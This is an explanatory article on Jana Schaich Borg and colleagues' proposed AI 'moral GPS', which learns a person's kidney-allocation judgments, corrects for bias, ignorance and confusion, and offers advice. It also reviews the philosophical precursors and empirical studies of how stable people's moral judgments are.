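# Jana Schaich Borg and co-authors' proposal for AI moral advisors

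## The problem the proposal addresses, and the ideas it builds on

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that helps a person make moral decisions but leaves the decision to the person. Jana Schaich Borg, a neuroscientist at Duke University, has proposed one with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. It would learn how a user judges moral cases, correct for errors that the user would disown, and offer the result as advice. Schaich Borg calls such a tool a "moral GPS". The three co-wrote the book *Moral AI* (2024), which covers the ethics of AI more widely. The most detailed account of the method is in Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021).

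### Errors in moral judgment

Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg begin with a case that a kidney transplant surgeon described to them. A call woke him at 3 a.m. A kidney donor had died in a car crash, and he had to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He had only a few minutes, because the chances of a successful transplant were falling, the staff had to prepare the patient, and he had to leave for the hospital. He was groggy and had no time to look at charts. They add that he presumably liked some of his patients more than others.

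Hospitals have ethics committees partly so that people can make such judgments in better conditions. But committee members rarely have time to review all the relevant information either. They may give some colleagues' views more weight than others' equally valid ones, and they can fall into groupthink. Their values may also differ from those of the surrounding community, which pays for the hospital if it is public.

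Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg trace bad moral judgments to several sources. People may not know the relevant facts, or may forget or overlook them. They get confused when there are many considerations on both sides. Intense anger, disgust or fear can make them focus on only a few of the relevant facts, or on something morally irrelevant, such as a person's height. They are also biased, in a broad sense that includes cognitive biases, racial and gender prejudice, and favouritism towards themselves, their families and their friends.

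The proposal also depends on the claim that people already count these things as errors. Most of us criticise other people's moral judgments as ignorant or biased, even while we fail to apply the same test to our own. If people do see these as errors, a machine that corrects for ignorance or bias doesn't impose an outside standard on its user. The claim is plausible for most of the list, but favouritism is a harder case, since many people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers and would not call that a bias. Agreement on the list also does little to settle a particular dispute, because each side tends to accuse the other of the same faults, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge.

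They propose predicting what each side would judge without the errors. They take the idea from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in 1972 that Americans knew little of the information relevant to the morality of the death penalty, and that with better information they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". Researchers tested this "Marshall Hypothesis" in 1976, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg regard it as confirmed. They also compare moral judgment with language. People who know English grammar still make slips when tired, and linguists distinguish their knowledge from those slips. Similarly, a person's idealised judgment (the one they would make if not misled by ignorance, confusion or bias) may differ from the one they express when tired.

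### From drugs to advisors

Moral enhancement is any deliberate attempt to improve people's moral judgment, motivation or conduct by drugs, training or technology. Religion and education are old forms of it. Much of the recent philosophical debate has been about biological methods, such as using oxytocin or serotonin to make people more trusting and cooperative, using propranolol to reduce racial bias, and stimulating the brain magnetically. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that such interventions are urgent and should be compulsory, because human morality evolved for a kind of society that no longer exists.

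In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) review the objections to these treatments. The treatments may harm health and threaten autonomy and personal identity. If they are voluntary, those who decline can exploit those who accept. Lara and Deckers also find the approach simplistic, since trusting an untrustworthy person is not a moral improvement. Acting well requires people to interpret situations, deliberate and have reasons, and a drug that makes someone more cooperative provides none of these.

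Savulescu later helped design an alternative. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) point out that conservative critics of enhancement mostly object to the biomedical means, not to making people more moral through schools or computers. Software outside the body, which people can use or ignore, should therefore escape their objections. Giubilini and Savulescu don't call it better than drugs, because they think that depends on whether the conservative objections are sound and on the risks and benefits of each intervention.

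Giubilini and Savulescu use everyday examples. A man who cares about the environment wants to recycle his cup, but he does not know what it is made of or where the contents of a particular bin end up. A shopper who cares about animals has no time in the shop to find out which eggs are really free-range, so relies on the packaging. The user of their proposed advisor would tell it which values to apply. The software would then gather facts about the options, compare each option with those values, and recommend the best match or a ranked list. Few people could state a moral theory if asked, so the software might also ask the user about different situations, store the answers and work out a set of rules from them. A panel of moral experts would add "moral filters" to stop the advisor from recommending, for instance, theft or killing.

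### The ideal observer

Giubilini and Savulescu present their advisor as a version of the ideal observer, an imagined judge who is informed, rational and impartial, and whose reactions serve as a guide to right and wrong. Jason Kawall notes that philosophers have read both David Hume and Adam Smith as ideal observer theorists, and that the best-known explicit defence of the theory is Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951). Firth offered a theory of what moral statements mean, in which calling an act wrong means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with disapproval. His observer knows every non-ethical fact and can picture and use all of them at once. It is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal person. Critics objected that no such being exists, which Giubilini and Savulescu take as a reason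 to build something that comes closer to one than a human can.

Giubilini and Savulescu had to change Firth's theory to design an AI advisor based on it. Firth could not limit his observer to the morally relevant facts, because he was trying to define morality, and a test of moral relevance would have assumed the definition. A working program has to select facts, and in Giubilini and Savulescu's design the user's own values determine which ones it collects. Its verdicts are therefore conditional. For example, it tells a user that she ought to go to a certain restaurant if her principle is to reduce animal suffering. A utilitarian and a Catholic could get opposite answers about the same case.

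The advisor has the other traits of Firth's observer in weaker form. It has no emotions, though it may advise that anger or compassion is appropriate. It is consistent in that it gives the same advice when the criteria and facts are the same. Since a program is not a normal person, Giubilini and Savulescu attribute normality to the human and the software together. The advisor is also disinterested "unless specifically instructed" otherwise. This is a large concession, because an egoist can use it to pursue his own interests more efficiently, within whatever limits the filters set. The advisor keeps the observer's role of correcting facts and reasoning, but it mostly takes the user's values as given.

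Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg draw directly on Firth and cite neither of the two earlier designs. They require the observer to be informed, rational and impartial because those qualities exclude the errors on their list. They also claim less than Firth did, treating an ideal observer's disapproval as evidence that an act is wrong and allowing that ideal observers might sometimes be mistaken. An AI that imitates one would therefore give its user a reason to reconsider a judgment, but would not settle what is right.

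### An assistant that asks questions

Lara and Deckers think the kind of advisor Giubilini and Savulescu propose leaves people too passive. Once users have chosen their values, they only accept or reject the machine's conclusions. They do not need to understand how those conclusions follow from their values, and if the machine broke down, they might judge no better than before. The machine also does not prompt them to question the values they chose.

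Giubilini and Savulescu had anticipated some of this. They expect the advisor to give unwelcome answers and count that as a benefit. A utilitarian whose advisor tells her to give most of her income to charity might decide to give a third of it, or might conclude that she is not a utilitarian. Neither pair of authors ran an experiment to test whether real users would rethink their principles in this way or simply defer to the software.

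The assistant that Lara and Deckers propose instead has no built-in values and recommends no verdict. The user offers a first answer to a moral problem, and the system cross-examines it, much as Socrates does in Plato's dialogues. It asks what a word means, or whether the user knows that two of her assertions contradict each other or that a claim has no scientific basis. It can report what moral philosophers have argued on the issue and warn when a conclusion departs far from common sense. Sensors would let it warn the user about hunger, heat, noise or lack of sleep. After the user decides, it can advise on how to carry out the decision. Lara and Deckers concede that none of this acts directly on a weak will, but they hope that good arguments would have some effect on motivation, as would virtual reality that makes the consequences for distant people vivid. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for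 Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) went further and argued that AI can do more than human teaching to improve people's morals only if it strengthens their capacity to decide for themselves.

Cross-examination takes time, so it suits someone who is wondering over several months whether to give up meat better than it suits the surgeon at 3 a.m., who has only a few minutes. He would learn nothing new from sensors showing that he was tired, and he would then have to answer a series of questions. The Duke team's advisor would give him an answer to compare with his own. Unlike Giubilini and Savulescu's main design, it would infer the user's values largely from their judgments about many cases, and the user would not need to state any principles.

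### The project at Duke

The team has explored ways to program human morality into computers since 2015, with kidney exchange as the test case, according to *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence*, the Templeton World Charity Foundation's record of a $205,147 grant. The grant ran from July 2018 to August 2020, with Schaich Borg as director. Its four aims were to find out how defects such as ignorance, bias and fatigue affect moral judgments, to compare judgments within and between groups of people, to combine individual and group judgments as a guide to social choices, and to learn how to present information so that decision-makers become more receptive to guidance. Algorithms of this kind cannot replace human moral judgment, according to the record.

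The researchers also had uses besides advice in mind. In the same period, Conitzer and Schaich Borg led a team of staff and students, to which Skorburg contributed, whose stated goal was a moral AI "to direct autonomous agents". Duke University's *Moral Artificial Intelligence* gives self-driving cars and drones as examples. The team built a prototype website that asked people which factors a kidney exchange algorithm should and should not consider. Answers to such questions could be used in a machine that acts by itself or in one that advises a doctor. By 2021, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg were writing about AI that advises doctors, and they said explicitly that they did not want to hand the doctor's decision over to an AI in the foreseeable future.

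OpenAI later funded further work. Duke University's entry for the grant, *Making Moral AI*, gives its dates as July 2022 to June 2026 but doesn't list an amount. heise online's *Predicting moral decisions* reported $1 million over three years, ending in 2025. It also cited a TechCrunch report that Sinnott-Armstrong had said he was not allowed to discuss the work.

Schaich Borg told herCAREER in an interview that people can correct a biased algorithm only after they have defined what they are trying to fix, and that more than 20 official definitions of fairness exist. Money will not remove this difficulty. She described AI as "just a lens" on questions that society has to answer anyway.

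### Why kidneys, and who allocates them

Kidneys are scarce enough that someone has to choose who receives them. American Kidney Fund's *Kidney failure* (2026) reports 97,059 Americans on the waiting list, compared with 28,378 transplants in 2025. In 2024, 3,743 adult candidates left the list because they died and another 4,901 because they had become too sick for a transplant, according to Lentine, Smith and colleagues' *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. The supply is not reliably growing, either. Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reports the first fall in kidneys from deceased donors in more than a decade.

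Choosing who gets a kidney is partly a medical decision and partly a moral one. Almost everyone thinks that urgency should count and race should not, but people disagree about whether a patient's criminal record or number of children should. Computers already help make this choice in kidney exchanges. Suppose a husband wants to give a kidney to his wife and a sister wants to give one to her brother, but neither donor is compatible with the intended recipient. If the husband matches the brother and the sister matches the wife, they can swap. With many donors and patients, the possible swaps become too complicated for any person to work out, so exchanges rely on algorithms, and somebody has to decide what those algorithms should favour.

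In the United States, national policy largely determines who receives a kidney from a deceased donor. *Is it really a list?*, by UNOS, the contractor that built the matching software, explains the procedure. Committees of transplant professionals, patients, donor families and members of the public write the policy. The software ranks compatible patients anew for each donated organ, and the organ is offered to them in that order. A patient's transplant team has one hour to accept or decline.

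Lentine and colleagues note that the ranking depends mainly on how long a patient's kidneys have been failing. According to the federal agency HRSA, the kidneys likely to last longest also go first to the patients likely to need them longest, and children and patients whose immune systems reject most kidneys get extra priority. Income and celebrity play no part, according to UNOS's *How organs are matched*.

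The surgeon's story doesn't fit this system well. Under the American rules, a surgeon normally accepts or declines an organ offered for one of his patients, rather than choosing among them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not say where or when the episode took place, and organs sometimes go to patients out of sequence, which Lentine and colleagues call a growing concern. Either way, the surgeon is under time pressure. But participants in the Duke surveys choose which of two patients should get a kidney, and in the United States that decision belongs mostly to the committees that write the policy and the people who design exchange algorithms.

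## An AI that learns one person's moral judgments and corrects them

A program that advises the kidney surgeon needs a source of moral standards. In the top-down approach, a programmer gives it general principles to apply to each case. In the bottom-up approach, it learns moral judgment from many cases that people have already judged, with no principles or categories given in advance. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think neither approach is good enough alone, so they propose a hybrid in which people name the features that matter and machine learning finds how each person combines them.

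### Why not program a moral theory

Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics are the most familiar top-down proposal. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two. Taken literally, the clause about inaction would require robots to roam the world preventing every harm to humans. If one person attacks another and a robot can protect the victim only by injuring the attacker, it breaks the first law whatever it does. The laws also don't determine what a robot should do when one human orders it to go to the United States and another to the United Kingdom.

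Consequentialists hold that we should do whatever has the best consequences for everyone in the long run. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg warn that an AI programmed to minimise suffering and death might kill all humans now, because nobody would be left to suffer or die later. A consequentialist can reply that a sensible theory also counts the good in the lives that would be lost. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the machine would need information about how every option affects everyone far into the future. It is unclear how anyone could supply that information or whether a computer could process it. A programmer could restrict the calculation to certain people and the near future, but would then have to justify the restriction.

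Simple rules need much less information, because a computer can check whether an act breaks a promise without forecasting what will follow. But if the rules have no exceptions, most people will reject some of the verdicts. Immanuel Kant, for example, seems to have held that lying is wrong even when it is the only way to save a friend from an assassin.

Other theorists allow one duty to override another. W. D. Ross listed seven basic duties, including fidelity, gratitude and justice. In medical ethics, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. These theories are more plausible, but words like "justice" are too vague to program, and a programmer would have to specify which duty takes priority when two conflict. Chapter 6 of *Moral AI* illustrates the problem with a surgeon who has duties to two patients when only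 one kidney is available. Schaich Borg and her co-authors say in the chapter that the list of exceptions a programmer would need seems endless, according to a summary by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas.

Even if a theory had none of these problems, somebody would still have to choose it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call this the biggest problem for the top-down approach, because moral theorists want different principles and it is hard to justify any one set to theorists who prefer another. In *Can artificial intelligence help us be more moral*, Templeton World Charity Foundation's interviews with the three *Moral AI* authors, Sinnott-Armstrong said they were not trying to build their own favourite theory into a machine and have everybody agree with it.

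### Why not learn from cases alone

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg imagine a bottom-up study in which 1,000 participants would each describe 100 moral problems in their own words and indicate which option was wrong. Each participant would then judge about 100 problems that others had written. A deep-learning system would look for patterns in the wording of 90% of the scenarios and try to predict people's judgments about the remaining 10%. The researchers would revise the system where it failed and test it again on new scenarios. They would not have to choose a moral theory, because nobody would tell the system which features to consider, such as consequences or promises.

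The system needs a huge amount of data because, without a list of relevant categories, it has to consider every word, including whether a writer put "a" or "the". It also gives no reasons, and patients who do not get a kidney deserve to know why. It might correctly predict that people would judge an act wrong, but from patterns that no human would recognise as a reason for the judgment.

The objection about data has weakened since 2021, because language models now learn from huge amounts of ordinary text before anyone trains them on moral cases. In *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, Schaich Borg cites Delphi, an AI whose answers to ethical questions human raters found acceptable 92% of the time. But a particular surgeon might not give the answer that most raters accept, and a high score doesn't supply the missing reasons.

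### The hybrid method, step by step

The team starts by asking people which features of patients should influence who gets a kidney and which should not. The researchers use the answers to list the morally relevant features and the features to leave out because people themselves regard them as biases. They planned to survey doctors and hospital administrators as well as the public.

The raw answers need editing because they are often vague and different people describe the same feature in different words. People who spend only a few minutes on a survey may also omit features they would consider relevant if they thought of them. The researchers therefore clarify the features, merge duplicates and add some that ethicists have proposed. Because their own biases could affect these edits, they show the edited list to new participants, who can add or remove features, and they repeat the process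 if necessary.

In the early surveys, the vast majority of participants wanted to exclude a patient's race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, politics, wealth and dependence on government aid. Almost all accepted urgency, time on the waiting list, the likelihood of a successful transplant, age, current health and life expectancy. Most also wanted to count smoking and alcohol or drug abuse. Participants were divided about mental health, criminal records and dependents. Some of this agreement may be weaker than it looks, because people who say age matters may be using it as a stand-in for life expectancy. The researchers can find out only by varying the two separately.

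The team also needs to know how much each feature matters. People seem to be better at naming relevant features than at reporting their weights, so the researchers infer the weights from pairwise comparisons, in which they describe two patients and ask which one should get the kidney. In an example from Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020), published in *AI Methods in Bioethics*, patient A is 34, has two dependents and has a history of three alcoholic drinks a day. Patient B is 46, has one dependent and has no history of drinking. Age and dependents favour A, while alcohol favours B. One answer reveals little, but a long series of such conflicts can show how a participant weighs the features against each other. The number of possible comparisons grows exponentially with the number of features, so the researchers study a few features at a time and ask the questions they expect to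 be most informative.

On the team's website, participants could also flip a coin. If someone flips a coin when two patients' life expectancies differ by one year but not when they differ by ten, the researchers learn how large a difference has to be before it matters to that person. This evidence is imperfect because people might also flip a coin when they find a choice painful or think chance is the fairest way to decide.

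Machine learning then fits a model to each person's choices. Sinnott-Armstrong told an interviewer from the Templeton World Charity Foundation that a participant might make 30 to 50 choices, after which the computer would predict ten new ones. If it got eight right, it would use the two misses to adjust the model and then predict another ten. The team had tried this at a computer science conference, where the predictions were better than chance but not as good as they had hoped. The advisor that he and Skorburg later imagined for the surgeon would train on hundreds of conflicts, and a busy doctor may not have time to judge that many.

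The model uses features that people named, so they can inspect it and recognise at least some of their own reasons. For instance, someone may give the kidney to a younger patient because the other patient is old. People may also find that their choices depend on things they had said should not matter.

### Correcting for bias, ignorance and confusion

A model that only imitated the surgeon would also repeat his mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want it to predict his idealised judgment, so they propose a way to correct for each kind of error.

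In the interviews, Sinnott-Armstrong defined bias as deciding on the basis of factors that one thinks should not count. If people say that race should be irrelevant but it affects their choices, Skorburg and colleagues would remove it from the model. Another option is never to tell participants a patient's race. Neither step removes indirect bias, because other facts, such as postal codes, are correlated with race and wealth. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would therefore compare the chances of black and white patients who are otherwise alike, and adjust the model if the chances differ. This comparison requires the system as a whole to have data about race, even though race must not affect its advice.

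Schaich Borg and co-authors propose correcting for ignorance with an experimental procedure based on the "Marshall Hypothesis" about the death penalty. Researchers could test what participants know, or give them one of four levels of information, from none to a lot, and measure how their judgments change. If a woman changes her mind after learning a fact that she considers relevant, she should agree that her later judgment is better, or at least closer to her real values. A model could then estimate what other participants would say if they knew the same fact. The only test of the hypothesis they cite, from 1976, concerned capital punishment, so it leaves open whether better information would predictably shift judgments about kidneys.

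To detect confusion, researchers could describe patients who differ in three, six or nine features. Suppose a participant gives great weight to alcohol use when there are nine features, but not when there are three. The extra detail may have confused her, in which case the model should predict what she would say about the simpler case. But she may also have had a good reason to treat alcohol differently given the other facts, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

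People also judge the same case differently on different days, or when the order or wording changes. If researchers understood these effects, an AI could predict what someone would say after seeing both versions of the case. Uncertainty is another difficulty, since nobody knows exactly how long a patient will live. The model should correct clear mistakes in reasoning about risk but respect a person's legitimate aversion to it.

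Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledged in 2021 that they had not tested all of these suggestions for dealing with ignorance and confusion. They did not say which ones they had tested, and they reported no results. They claimed only that nothing in principle prevents researchers from gathering the information an AI would need.

### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. It uses an additive model, which scores an option by multiplying each feature by a fixed weight and adding the results. Suppose a surgeon's past choices imply a weight of 0.10 for each year of life gained, 0.30 for each dependent and 0.20 for each year on the waiting list. She now has one donor kidney and two patients who need it.

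| Feature | Weight | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 0.10 | 10 years: 1.0 | 15 years: 1.5 |
| Dependents | 0.30 | 2: 0.6 | none: 0 |
| Years waiting | 0.20 | 1 year: 0.2 | 4 years: 0.8 |
| **Score** | | **1.8** | **2.3** |

The surgeon also knows patient A personally, which adds 0.7 points to A's score in her mind. That brings it to 2.5, so she leans towards A. When someone asks her on a calm day whether knowing a patient should matter, she says no. The advisor therefore sets that weight to zero and compares A's 1.8 with the other patient's 2.3.

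A standard formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The chance that she would choose B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is B's score minus A's. Equal scores give 50%. Here d is 0.5, so the predicted probability is about 62%. With the personal connection included, d is −0.2 and the probability falls to about 45%.

The corrected prediction favours one patient only slightly, and it depends on estimated weights. If the true weight for a dependent were 0.60 instead of 0.30, patient A would win by 2.4 to 2.3 without any favouritism. How the researchers removed the bias would also matter. If they left personal acquaintance out of the data while it was still influencing the surgeon's choices, the model might attribute its effect to a correlated factor, such as time on the waiting list. It is safer to include acquaintance, measure its weight, and then remove that weight from the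 model.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not believe that moral thinking is this simple, and they make fun of the idea of subtracting four kilograms of fault from five kilograms of dependents. Having five children may count in a patient's favour, but perhaps not if the patient was convicted of child abuse. A short time on the waiting list may count less against someone who was diagnosed late because they had worse access to doctors. Experiments also give reason to doubt that people add up fixed weights. A more complex model could include such interactions, but it would need more data and might be harder for the surgeon to understand.

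Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say the disagreement gives the surgeon a reason to stop and reflect, and to consult others if there is time, but does not oblige her to give the kidney to B. If the prediction had matched her first judgment, she could have been more confident in that judgment. Sinnott-Armstrong explained in the interviews that an ethics committee could use the advisor in the same way. Suppose the committee has an hour to decide ten cases, and the computer's predictions differ from the members' initial views in two of them. The members can spend the hour on those two. They may discover that they had overlooked something or favoured a friend of the hospital. They may also decide the computer is wrong and add their conclusion to its data to improve its later predictions.

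### The moral GPS

Schaich Borg presented the moral GPS at a US National Academies workshop on 26 March 2024 and described it as still in development. Users would design, correct and fine-tune a model of their own moral judgments through an interactive interface, at a time when they were calm and could think. Later, when they faced a difficult decision, the tool would show them what their "calm, rested, and thoughtful self" would think was right, and flag decisions that did not fit the model they had said they wanted to use. The team had been applying the approach to kidney allocation and was extending it to other scarce medical resources and to hiring and promotion.

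This version relies less on experiments to detect errors. The user avoids some errors by training the model in good conditions, and removes others by inspecting the model and changing it. That is why Schaich Borg insists on models that people can understand. She expects users to become clearer about what they believe and why as they make the model more accurate. One of her slides shows a user saying "I didn't know I thought that!"

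If the surgeon in the invented example discovers the 0.7 points for knowing a patient, she can delete them or decide that loyalty matters more than she had realised. In *Computational ethics* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues, including Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer, recommend a computational version of reflective equilibrium, the philosophical practice of adjusting principles and considered judgments until they fit together. The moral GPS could help one person do something similar, and that person might learn from building it even without ever taking its advice.

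Unlike a driver, who can check a map against the roads, the user of a moral GPS can check it only against more of her own judgments. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg use the analogy with navigation to make a narrower point, that drivers often rightly trust a GPS over their instincts because they know they are ignorant and confused about the route. The National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) credits Schaich Borg and two other speakers with the point that clear directions on the screen are as important as a good mapping algorithm. Schaich Borg had told the Templeton interviewer that people with strong moral convictions may find it very hard to hear that a decision is inconsistent with their own values, and that nobody yet knew the best way to tell them.

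### One person's morality or a group's

The team also wants to model groups. Schaich Borg told the interviewer that an AI could give people the most impartial version of themselves and, separately, the most impartial version of their community. The individual version checks whether a decision is consistent with the user's other judgments, so it cannot help much if the user is consistently prejudiced. She therefore also wanted to tell people how their judgments compare with those of their local group, their profession or the whole population.

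It is hard to get enough data from one person. A group can supply plenty, but its members disagree, and someone has to decide how to combine their views. Conitzer described this as a kind of voting problem, and Schaich Borg said it was the part she was most nervous about.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call their general method artificial improved democracy (AID), a name that fits the group version best. They call it democracy because it begins with surveys of the public, improved because it corrects for common errors, and artificial because a computer program carries it out. They would extend it to intensive care, law, business and personal life. In one of their examples, a cancer patient agrees to join an early drug trial. Such patients often expect far more benefit than the evidence supports. Researchers could ask whether they would still take part if they understood the odds, and some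 might, however low the chance of benefit.

A group model can also set policy or control a machine that acts by itself. In the interviews, Sinnott-Armstrong said that such a machine should reflect human morality in general, since an individual might be acting out of self-interest. The surgeon's advisor only has to represent the surgeon, who still makes the decision.

### The moral assumptions that remain

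The method avoids choosing between consequentialism and its rivals, but someone still has to make a moral choice about which influences count as errors. Sinnott-Armstrong's definition of bias in the interviews implies that a surgeon who sincerely believes doctors should favour their friends is not biased when he does so. But Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also require an ideal observer to be impartial, which would rule out the favouritism. An advisor for that surgeon could not both respect his values and correct them.

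Sinnott-Armstrong accepts some limits that do not depend on what people believe. He was content for North Carolina and California to differ over whether a criminal record should count against a patient, but said it would be "horrendous" for a state to refuse kidneys to all African Americans. Most people will agree with him, though the distinction is a moral judgment about which local values to respect.

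When the researchers edit the features, they also decide whether "health" is one feature or several, and whether to describe a patient's drinking as a medical fact or as misbehaviour. Retesting the list reduces their influence, but the result still depends on whom they ask. Schaich Borg noted that the early answers came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Inspecting a finished model also requires judgment. Awad and colleagues point out that if an algorithm uncovers hidden criteria in doctors' decisions about scarce treatment, ethicists and clinicians, with input from the public, would have to decide whether those criteria are sound or are biases.

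Training the model when the user is calm also relies on the assumption that calm judgments deserve more trust than emotional ones. Schaich Borg said in the interviews that she does not rank deliberation above emotion, and that some people think having the right emotions is what matters. A surgeon who feels sudden compassion for a patient at 3 a.m. may be making a mistake, or may have noticed something he missed when he trained the model.

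## Whether a person's moral judgments can be modelled

The team has run its main experiments on kidney allocation, with members of the public judging invented patients. Doctors who make such decisions for a living might answer differently.

### Public judgments in a kidney exchange

In 2020 Rachel Freedman, Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong, John Dickerson and Conitzer published *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. They surveyed people about who should get a kidney and used the answers to design a way of breaking ties in a kidney exchange, according to *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). Dickerson later reused the survey with a different group, and *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and was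 either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. These traits give eight possible patients and 28 pairs, and 289 people judged every pair.

As a group, the respondents ranked young light drinkers highest and old heavy drinkers lowest. Age generally mattered more than drinking, but the respondents might still prefer an older patient to a young heavy drinker who had also had cancer.

This early work showed that researchers could turn surveyed moral judgments into something an algorithm can use, but it modelled a group. A group's pooled ranking can stay the same even when its members disagree and change their answers, because opposite changes cancel out. An advisor for one surgeon has only her answers to learn from, so other people's answers can't offset changes in hers.

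### The same question on different days

Boerstler and colleagues, including Schaich Borg and her two *Moral AI* co-authors, studied how consistent each person's judgments are. They asked people to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers expected almost everyone to agree on three of these pairs and opinions to differ on the other three. They ran two studies with different features, and analysed only people who had answered at least half of the questions, 19 in one study and 52 in the other.

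In one of the hard pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work after the transplant. The answers split 53% to 47%, and participants, on average, departed from their usual answer about 14% of the time.

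According to the paper's abstract, this response instability is 10 to 18% for controversial pairs. The averages for the four pairs that really divided people range from 10 to 14%, compared with 1% or less for the easy pairs in the larger study. Only 5 of the 52 people in that study never changed an answer to a repeated pair.

Instability in a person's answers limits how accurately any fixed model can predict them, because such a model always gives the same prediction for the same question. If someone chooses patient A 86% of the time, the model does best by always predicting A, and it will still be wrong 14% of the time. If someone chooses A 60% of the time, no fixed model can be right more than 60% of the time, however much data it has.

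Inconsistency in a person's moral judgments also complicates the advice. A model that has perfectly learned a surgeon's usual answers might still disagree with her about one time in seven in hard cases, even if she is not biased, ignorant or confused. She would have to work out whether a given disagreement was a sign of one of these problems.

Boerstler and colleagues looked for reasons why participants changed their answers. Haste does not seem to be one, since people took longer over their unusual answers to the hard pairs than over their usual ones. The number of features on which the patients differed did not explain much either. The best predictor was how close the decision was. Participants were more likely to switch when a model of their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. This is a difficulty for the method, because close decisions reveal the most about how a person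 trades one feature against another.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person gave the same prediction about 80% of the time, compared with about 74% for models of two different people. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because each same-person model used a single session of about 60 answers, while the models of different people used all of their sessions. Even when a simulated person followed fixed rules perfectly, models fitted to single sessions matched only 88 or 89% of the time. So a good part of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from having too few answers, and the rest suggests that people judge somewhat differently from one session to the next.

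In a later, larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions, usually about two days apart, and analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. The patients had eight features this time, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answers between 6 and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. People who weighed more features also gave less stable answers.

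The researchers then tested how much this affects prediction. They sorted participants by how often they changed their answers and by how much the models fitted to their separate sessions disagreed. 153 people were in the less stable half on both measures, and 147 were in the more stable half on both. When the researchers trained one neural network per person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. They also trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, on everyone's answers together. The gap was only 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors about every group than the individual networks did.

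In three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as time passed after training. The sessions covered only days, so a surgeon who resembles these participants may need to retrain her moral GPS well within a year.

### How people reach a decision

Even someone whose moral judgments never change may not make them by adding up weighted features. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public in 2024. Each imagined joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys, said which patient features should matter, and then judged three pairs of patients while thinking aloud. Two of the pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues' hard cases.

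Half of the interviewees used thresholds or transformed a feature in some other way instead of counting every unit equally. Some ignored small differences, some ranked the features and looked at a lower one only when the patients were close on a higher one, and others gave each patient points. When the interviewers described five possible strategies, many interviewees chose weighing features as the closest to their own, but they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. That supports the team's decision to infer the weights from choices.

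One interviewee's view of dependents shows how an additive model can fail. This person cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because the suffering is enormous whether one child or two lose a parent. In the invented example of the surgeon, each dependent added 0.30 to a patient's score, so a second child counted as much as the first, or as three extra years of life. No single weight per dependent can represent the interviewee's view. Any weight above zero puts a patient with one child ahead of an otherwise identical patient with none, but it also puts a patient with two children ahead of the patient with one. A weight of zero treats all three alike.

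Programmers could fix this case by recording dependents as yes or no. That would not be enough for two other interviewees, for whom the weight of one feature depended on the value of another. They thought child dependents mattered only if the children were young, or if the patient was young and so probably had young children.

Four of the 20 people interviewed changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments. Some said more information about the patients could change their minds. Since each person judged only three pairs of patients, the interviews can't show which kind of model would best predict their judgments. People may also leave out some of their real reasons, or not know them.

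Keswani and colleagues suggest models that combine rules with weights, for example by following a person's rules when those rules settle a case and adding up weighted features when they don't. They also recommend short discussions alongside surveys, because surveys record answers but not the reasoning behind them.

Thirteen of the 20 interviewees thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. Some hoped that AI would be free of human biases, including their own. Others worried about errors, bias against marginalised groups and a lack of empathy. One interviewee wanted to "do what the computer says, and not have to feel regret or guilt". The team does not want people to use an advisor this way. Another objected that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might rank priorities differently from how the interviewee would.

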